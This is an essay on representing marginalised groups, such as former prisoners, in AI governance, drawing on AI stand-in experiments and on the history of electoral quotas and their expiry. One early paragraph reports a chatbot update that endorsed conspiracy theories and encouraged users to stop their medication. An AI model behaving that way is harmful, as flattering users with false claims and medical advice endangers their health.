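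Patterns across many cases can reveal a problem that no individual could recognise. A person refused a loan by a bank's software cannot tell whether it accepts similar people of another race. One model for the proposal is the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Researchers later analysed the reports and found that the extra risk appeared to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues think that sorting the reports by demographic group from the start would have shown this sooner. Putting a young man on a vaccine committee would probably not have revealed this pattern.

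Users can also catch what a developer has missed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT endorse conspiracy theories and encourage users to stop taking their medication. The company withdrew it about a week later, after complaints spread on social media. Problems that affect few people or don't make an entertaining post are less likely to spread that way, so Dai and colleagues want a permanent system.

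But distrust can distort such a system. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice to 20 per cent of former prisoners and 5 per cent of other users. If former prisoners report 5 per cent of these incidents and the others report 20 per cent, each group will send ten reports per 1,000 users, and the harm will look evenly spread. Former prisoners would also have to disclose their records before anyone could sort the reports by group. Statistical methods may correct for uneven reporting, but the administrator would need some idea of how often each group stays silent. Community researchers could help by asking people about incidents they never reported.

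Finding a pattern does not oblige anyone to act on it. Dai and colleagues describe a study in which Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations as a result.

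### AI stand-ins

An AI agent could also attend a meeting in a person's place. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Each agent first interviews the person it represents. The agents then discuss the topic in writing, under aliases, and each sends one message per round so that none can speak more often than the others. A separate AI agent drafts a policy and revises it during the discussion.

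Such agents could take part in many more discussions than a person has time for, including highly technical ones. A company could also let them use confidential information that it would not show the public.

Anthis and colleagues began with 368 invented people, or personas, whose life stories a language model had written. In 1,000 discussions, the personas' agents drafted rules for large groups of AI agents working together. Personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 per cent of the time, but also in another group's policy 69 per cent of the time. Much of the apparent success therefore came from personas wanting similar things.

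To create more conflict, the researchers had agents divide a budget among four priorities in almost 6,000 further discussions. A persona got a budget closer to its preferences if it told its agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Agents that spoke later had more influence, and the underlying AI model also mattered.

An agent's instructions could matter about as much as having an agent in the discussion at all. In a repeat using only Google's models, a persona's own group chose a budget about 6.2 percentage points closer to the persona's wishes than other groups did. Telling an agent to write 100 words instead of 5, and to cooperate as little as possible instead of as much as possible, would make a difference of about 6.5 points if these effects are steady and add up (9.5 × 0.36 + 9 × 0.34 ≈ 6.5). A confident user who knows how to instruct an agent would have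 an advantage over a hesitant one, as she would in a meeting.

Finally, 746 Americans each tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety. They discussed it with four AI agents, sent an agent to discuss it for them, and answered questions from a single AI model that then wrote the budget alone. They liked taking part themselves best and the single model least. Anthis and colleagues report that sending an agent recovered 68 per cent of the difference in satisfaction between those two options and 82 per cent of the difference in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure depends on the measure, as the table shows.

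| Measure | Stand-in's advantage over single model (standardised) | Direct participation's advantage over single model (standardised) | Share of difference recovered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82 |
| Satisfaction questionnaire afterwards | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68 |
| Comparison of all three methods | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58 |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40 |

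No participant discussed the budget with another human, so we cannot tell from the experiment how stand-ins compare with a citizens' jury. When the researchers asked people to imagine a discussion with other humans, half preferred it and half preferred the stand-ins. Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

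The study did not test candour either. Some people might tell an AI interviewer things they would be ashamed to tell a person, while others might say less because they assume the company keeps the transcript.

### Speaking for people who have not made up their minds

Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) give reasons to doubt stand-ins that rely on group labels. They compared answers from four language models with those of 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When they told a model to answer as a member of a group, its answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of the group more than members' own answers. The model's answers also varied less than members' answers did.

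They trace the first fault to training text, which seldom records who wrote it, so what sighted people write about blindness mixes with what blind people write about themselves. The second fault arises because developers train models to produce likely text, which favours common answers over rare ones.

These findings apply less directly to an agent that has interviewed a former prisoner and can work from his own words. But interviews do not cover everything, and newer systems can also make people sound alike. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a public website where agents remember what users have told them and join discussions on their behalf. The researchers scored the similarity of opinions within each discussion, with 1 as the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic.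 In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words.

Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, so the comparison is rough. Still, agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that a model's usual views on a topic replace what the agent knows about its user. This is most likely when interests are uncrystallized, because the user has said nothing relevant.

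The widower with a companion chatbot may never have considered how he would feel if it reminded him at two in the morning that it was a machine. His agent could make a guess, possibly a good one, from what other widowers have written. An agent can also raise a new problem when people have written about something similar. For example, a model trained on arguments about the Confederate flag might well have flagged the patent renewal that Carol Moseley-Braun noticed in the Senate. But the agent cannot determine whether this widower would mind the reminder, and he may not know himself until he reads the proposed rule or lives with it for a week.

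Taking part also changes what people want. In the budget experiment, people's preferred budgets shifted by 15.4 points on average when they joined the discussion and by 13.9 when an agent took their place. An agent that relies on an interview given beforehand cannot report a later change in its user's views.

The widower should therefore hear from his agent before the panel votes. Habermolt lets users edit what their agents wrote, and a weekly email shows them something an agent did that may have misrepresented them. A company could have agents search each draft rule for points that might matter to particular people and ask those people about them. This would be a low-effort form of recursive representation, in which the agent suggests an interest the person might have, and the person decides whether he has it.

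### Authority to decide

A company can still ignore a user who corrects her agent, attends a town hall and reports every fault. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), a November proposal for national AI models with Denmark as its example, addresses this problem using Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation. On the lowest rungs, organisers stage participation to justify decisions they have already made. The middle rungs are tokenism, in which organisers inform and consult people but need not act on the answers. On the top rungs, citizens share power or hold it.

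Beltoft and colleagues regard public input on an AI constitution as largely tokenism. They argue that it can show where a model's behaviour conflicts with its stated values, but cannot resolve conflicts between values or produce the constitution's text. They would give those jobs to a committee with delegated authority, ideally made up of developers and citizens. If groups still disagreed, the committee would print the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing. Former prisoners who lost a vote would then have their wording ready for the next revision.

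The researchers simulated a committee of 50, half of them developers and half citizens drawn by lot, to see whether hostile citizens could fill a constitution with harmful rules. The process usually prevented this, even when 55 per cent of the population was hostile. But the simulation assumed that every developer acted in good faith, which a distrustful public would dispute. Giving developers 75 per cent of the seats protected the constitution almost completely, but meant the citizens could never outvote them.

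None of these studies varied power and presence separately, so they cannot show which matters more for trust. Black representatives did not raise Black constituents' trust in the wider political system, which suggests that presence alone is not enough. Yet the town halls raised trust in representatives without giving constituents any new power, and people rated the AI stand-ins as fair even though their budgets were not binding. A company could therefore win some trust through a process it is free to ignore. The town hall constituents could already vote their representatives out, however, because all 12 House members were running for re-election that year.

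Whether communication can be repaired without descriptive seats probably depends on whether people distrust the company's understanding or its motives. If a former prisoner thinks the company means well but would misunderstand him, a good community researcher may help as much as a panel member from his own background. If he thinks the company will do whatever makes money, neither is likely to reassure him. Giving the panel a limited power might reassure him, such as a right to delay a rule for 60 days or to receive a public answer to every recommendation. Before the company offers people like him a seat, it should tell them what the panel can require it to do.

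## Should descriptive seats expire as interests take shape and trust changes?

The company should also tell them how long the seat will last, because contingent reasons for a seat can lapse. Mansbridge expects special measures to become unnecessary once reform and social change have removed the barriers that kept a group out.

The reasons for a descriptive seat can expire at different times. An AI panel might reserve a seat for a former prisoner because she can spot problems that others overlook and because many prisoners might speak frankly only to her. If prisoners' organisations later publish detailed positions on chatbots, the panel may need her less for the first reason but still need her for the second. Whoever creates the seat should therefore record each reason for it, so that others can later check whether it still holds.

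Mansbridge also mentions a drawback that grows over time. A group that claims seats because of past exclusion has to publicly present itself as disadvantaged, which makes it harder to present its members as fully equal, and it has to do so again each time the seats are renewed.

### From constitutional quotas to scholarships

Mansbridge ranks the main ways of securing descriptive representatives from least to most fluid, meaning how easily people can change them:

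1. Quotas in a country's constitution.
2. Quotas in ordinary law.
3. Quotas in a party's constitution.
4. Electoral districts drawn so that a minority group forms the majority of voters.
5. Quotas that a party adopts by a simple decision.
6. Proportional representation, or cumulative voting, in which a voter may give several votes to one candidate.
7. "Enabling devices", such as training for candidates, limits on campaign spending, day care for elected officials and scholarships to law schools.

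She objects to permanent quotas because they are static and encourage essentialism. Cumulative voting leaves the choice to voters, who can concentrate their votes on someone from their own group or spread them among candidates who share their other interests. But in Illinois, which used it until 1982 in districts with three seats, the two main parties often put up only three candidates between them, so voters had little choice.

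Enabling devices are the easiest to change, but Mansbridge expected them to work more slowly. They also don't guarantee a result, so an AI company that advertised its panel in hostels might still appoint no former prisoners.

Arrangements that are easy to change are safest where someone can punish their misuse. Members and voters can punish a party that drops a quota, but a company that can abolish a panel seat at any time could do so right after the member criticises a product. Seats on an AI panel therefore need a firmer basis than an informal decision, though a less permanent one than a constitutional quota.

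### Why Mansbridge came to favour some quotas

Mansbridge took a warmer view of quotas in 2023, partly because she was disappointed with enabling devices. She knew of no law school that had even considered scholarships to train graduates from once-disenfranchised groups in public policy or running for office. A working-class woman who wanted to learn to run for office would find few places eager to teach her.

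Catalano Weeks's research also changed Mansbridge's mind. Besides the findings on parental leave, Mansbridge took from it that campaigns for quotas draw attention to women's issues and that quotas improve women's chances of becoming leaders. If quotas can also come to seem natural, that is a reason to keep a quota in place for several elections, because a party can hardly get used to a rule that keeps changing.

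Her support has limits. Legal quotas are easier to impose where voters choose between party lists than in the United States, where party leaders have little control over who runs in a district. She thought extending quotas to disadvantaged groups other than women would be particularly hard in both the United States and Europe, and that more fluid methods might suit those groups better for now.

Her example of a fluid method is Democrats' expectation that their members of Congress be diverse. By her figures, the white share of the party's House members in 2020 was 7 percentage points below that of the population. But she thinks such expectations work only when they fit electoral incentives, particularly among activists, and an AI company has no activists who could refuse to nominate its next panel.

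### Temporary seats that lasted

The United Nations convention on discrimination against women, adopted in 1979, permits "temporary special measures" to speed up equality. Governments must end these measures once women have equal opportunity and treatment. The convention sets no end date, so a government and its critics can disagree for decades about whether that condition has been met.

India's constitution of 1950 set a ten-year limit on the seats it reserved in parliament and the state assemblies for Scheduled Castes, whom other Hindus had long treated as untouchable, and for Scheduled Tribes. Parliament has extended the reservations by a decade seven times, most recently until 2030. But it allowed the president's power to nominate up to two Anglo-Indians to the lower house to lapse in 2020.

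The extensions might mean the groups still needed the seats, or that no party wanted to offend so many voters by ending them. A deadline that the legislature can extend at least forces it to vote, though seven extensions suggest the vote can become a formality.

In September 2023 India adopted a law reserving a third of the seats in the national and state assemblies for women, according to ORF, an Indian think tank. The law as passed would take effect only after a new census and a redrawing of constituencies, and would expire after 15 years unless parliament extended it.

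New Zealand created separate Māori electorates in 1867, originally for five years, and removed the time limit in 1876. They still exist. In a 2017 poll, 55 per cent of New Zealanders wanted to keep them and 36 per cent wanted to abolish them immediately or in the future.

### Seats owed by treaty

If the Māori seats existed only to correct a shortage of Māori members, they might look outdated. In 2017, Māori made up 23 per cent of parliament. Members from party lists and general electorates accounted for about 17 of those percentage points, enough to represent Māori in proportion to their share of the population without the reserved seats.

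In *Moving beyond "Contingent"*, Lara Greaves and Jennifer Curtin reject this reasoning. The Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840, made the two sides partners. They write that this partnership means Māori representation cannot depend on population figures, though it need not mean half the seats.

Mansbridge agreed that members of a group should "always" represent it where a treaty explicitly gives them that right, provided the treaty does not violate human rights. She would seriously object if a dominant group claimed that only people of its own "blood" could represent it, even if the group appealed to its unique cultural history.

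Her wording is narrower than the New Zealand case. The Treaty of Waitangi predates New Zealand's parliament and doesn't mention seats in it, so the Māori claim to seats rests on the principle of partnership. A parliament with a non-Māori majority could therefore abolish the seats and still say it had broken no explicit promise.

An AI company could take on a similar obligation. Suppose an Indigenous nation lets it train a model on recordings of the nation's language, in return for a seat on the panel that decides how the model may use them. Improved trust would not entitle the company to end the seat. The seat would last as long as the agreement, or as long as the company used the recordings.

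### What happened when seats in Mumbai reopened

Supporters of temporary seats hope that a group will keep some of its gains after the seats end. Mumbai offers an unusually good test because a lottery chose which city council wards to reserve for women, and each reservation lasted one election. In *Do Electoral Quotas Work after They Are Withdrawn?*, Bhavnani (2009) took wards that were open to everyone in 2002 and compared those that had been reserved in 1997 with those that had not. Because the reservations were random, the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

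Women won 21.6 per cent of previously reserved wards and 3.7 per cent of wards that had been open in both elections, according to Siasat's *Women win more than quotas*. Bhavnani found tentative evidence that this was because the reservations had brought in women who could win without them and had shown parties that women could win.

Every reserved ward elected a woman in 1997, but nearly four in five of those that reopened elected a man five years later. Supporters of expiry can point out that the reopened wards still elected women at a rate 18 points higher than other open wards, while opponents can point to the 78-point fall since 1997.

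Research elsewhere in India is less encouraging and suggests that one term in a reserved seat does not guarantee lasting change. *Quota Raj* examines over 25,000 village councils in Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh across four election cycles. In Rajasthan, an earlier reservation either had no effect on women's later chances of winning or reduced them. In Uttar Pradesh, it raised them by only 1 to 4 percentage points, from a base of 15 to 19 per cent. Bhavnani (2017), in *Do the Effects of Temporary Ethnic Group Quotas Persist?*, found that reservations for Scheduled Castes did not improve the group's chances of winning once the reservations ended.

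On an AI panel, the result would depend on how the company filled the seats after the reservation ended. If it appointed members, it might have learned from the first former prisoners that others would be worth appointing. If it used a lottery, a small group would again be missing from many panels, however well its earlier members had done, because the selection would be random.

### Who decides that the need has passed?

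The US Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) concerned districts drawn so that a minority group forms the majority, the fourth arrangement on Mansbridge's scale. States have drawn such districts to comply with Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids electoral rules that give voters of one race less opportunity than others to elect representatives of their choice. These districts are not descriptive seats in the strict sense, because their voters may elect anyone, but they have often led to the election of Black members.

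Only one of Louisiana's six congressional districts had a Black majority. After a federal judge found that this map probably violated Section 2, the state drew a second Black-majority district, which stretched about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. Other voters sued, and on 29 April 2026 the court struck down the new map by six votes to three. It held that Section 2 had not required the second district, so the state did not have a strong enough reason to use race in drawing it.

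At a hearing in October 2025, conservative justices pressed a lawyer for the NAACP on whether there should be a time limit on using race to draw districts, according to Fox News. The majority later wrote that an earlier case had left open whether the practice could "extend indefinitely into the future" despite changed conditions. It set no end date but made the requirements for challenging a map stricter. Challengers must now produce evidence that strongly suggests intentional discrimination in the present, and past discrimination and its lasting effects count for much less. The majority cited Black voters' turnout as a sign of progress, because it had exceeded white voters' turnout in two of the last five presidential elections.

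Justice Elena Kagan replied in her dissent that the law already stopped applying where the need had passed. Under the old test, challengers had to show that minority voters lived close together and that voting was racially divided. She called these requirements "built-in sunset clauses" because they would become impossible to meet as segregation and racially divided voting declined. The number of successful cases had fallen every decade. She also argued that only Congress could declare the law unnecessary, and doubted that its gains would survive without it.

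Both opinions make protection depend on present conditions instead of a date, but they differ on which conditions matter. The majority requires challengers to show racial differences in voting that party cannot explain. Where most Black voters are Democrats and most white voters are Republicans, much of the difference in how they vote no longer counts, even if Black voters' candidates keep losing. The law can therefore stop protecting Black voters even when no one votes differently.

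The ruling raised the possibility of a record fall in the number of Black members of Congress, but Democratic gains in the November midterms helped prevent one for now, according to NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026). This is weak evidence about whether the districts were still needed, since the next election may not favour the Democrats.

An AI company would face similar suspicion if it declared that former prisoners now trusted it, because ending their seats would save money and remove some critics. The members and the organisations that support them have an incentive to say that trust is as low as ever. Neither side should choose the signs of trust after seeing the results.

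### When formed interests conflict

Descriptive representatives can help end the need for their own seats. Mansbridge observed in 2023 that candidates now often take positions on childcare, sexual harassment, racial bias in policing and Black maternal health. These issues had been unformed, and she credits the change to the larger numbers of women and Black people in office. A voter who cares about childcare can now compare candidates' promises and depends less on guessing their views from their backgrounds.

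But once people know what they want, they may find that others want the opposite. Suppose former prisoners conclude that a chatbot should never help a landlord search for an applicant's old convictions. Landlords on the panel disagree, and discussion does not settle it, so the panel has to vote. If the former prisoners' seats have expired because their interests have taken shape, they will have no vote on the question.

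Mansbridge's rule for such conflicts is that each group should have votes in proportion to its numbers, which would give little protection to a group as small as former prisoners. She thinks that for a decision to be legitimate, the groups must also share power, or have interests that cut across one another so that the same people do not always lose, and minorities must have strong protection for their rights.

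A veto would protect former prisoners, but Mansbridge warns that vetoes favour the status quo, which on an AI panel is usually a rule the company wrote. If the chatbot already helps landlords search for convictions, a veto over new rules would not stop that. A right to make the company delay a rule and answer objections in public might help more, if it also covered existing rules.

A group can also keep its seat after the requirement that the holder share its background expires. In a vote, former prisoners mainly need someone who will reliably vote as they wish, so prisoners' organisations could appoint a lawyer who has never been to prison and replace her if she ignores them. She would be a worse choice for discussing an issue nobody has considered before, so the organisations should be free to send a former prisoner instead.

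### An expiry rule for an AI panel

Suppose a company reserves three of the 40 places on its panel for former prisoners. Its founding document gives two reasons: many former prisoners would not speak frankly to the company's staff, and few people have considered how a chatbot should treat someone with a criminal record. Each member serves a single two-year term, and the seats are reviewed before each term ends.

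Three people carry out the review. The company chooses one, prisoners' organisations choose another, and those two agree on a third. The company pays them in advance and has to give them the data they request. They publish their findings, and the company cannot overrule them.

To judge whether interests have taken shape, the reviewers look for three signs:

- Prisoners' organisations have published positions on at least eight of the ten main questions before the panel.
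- Former prisoners give similar answers when researchers ask them the same questions six months apart.
- Staff and other panel members had already listed at least nine in ten of the valid problems that the former prisoners raised in the past year.

The first two signs could appear while former prisoners were still noticing things that everyone else missed, so the reviewers require all three.

To judge communication, they run the experiment modelled on Broockman's, with former prisoners as the users and staff members who either have or have not been in prison. Suppose that, with 500 users in each group, 10 per cent reply to staff who have been in prison and 8 per cent reply to staff who have not. The gap is 2 points and the margin of error is about 3.5, so the true gap could be as large as 5.5 points.

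The reviewers should decide before the experiment how small the gap between the groups must be, say below 4 points. They should end the seats only if the whole range of likely values falls below that, even if the company announces that the experiment found no significant difference. With 2,000 people in each group and the same reply rates, the margin of error would shrink to about 1.8 points, so the gap would be at most 3.8 points and meet the threshold. The reviewers would also compare how much people disclosed, since someone can reply politely and leave out the worst part.

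The findings would then determine what happens to the seats.

| | Interests still unformed | Interests formed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People still hold back | Keep all three seats | Keep the seats, mainly to hear from people outside the panel |
| People speak frankly to staff | Keep the seats, mainly to notice new problems | End the requirement of shared background, and let prisoners' organisations fill one seat with anyone they choose |

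If the reviewers miss their deadline, the seats continue, so the company gains nothing by withholding data. Because the reviewers could start to renew the seats too readily, as India's parliament may have done, they have to publish new results for every sign at each review.

Good results might depend on keeping the seats. Former prisoners may speak frankly to the company's staff because they know someone like them sits on the panel and would notice if the staff ignored them. The company could test this with a lottery like Mumbai's. If it ran eight regional panels, it could end the seats on four of them, chosen at random, for one term. Eight panels are too few to reveal a small effect, but if replies fell sharply in the four regions that lost their seats, the reviewers could restore those seats.

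A new product could also reopen a question that the reviewers had considered closed. Suppose the company gives its chatbot a permanent memory, and a user mentions a conviction that a court later erases from his record. Neither the published positions nor the surveys would cover whether the chatbot should forget the conviction too. The founding document should therefore let the reviewers bring back the seats for that subject before the company releases the product.
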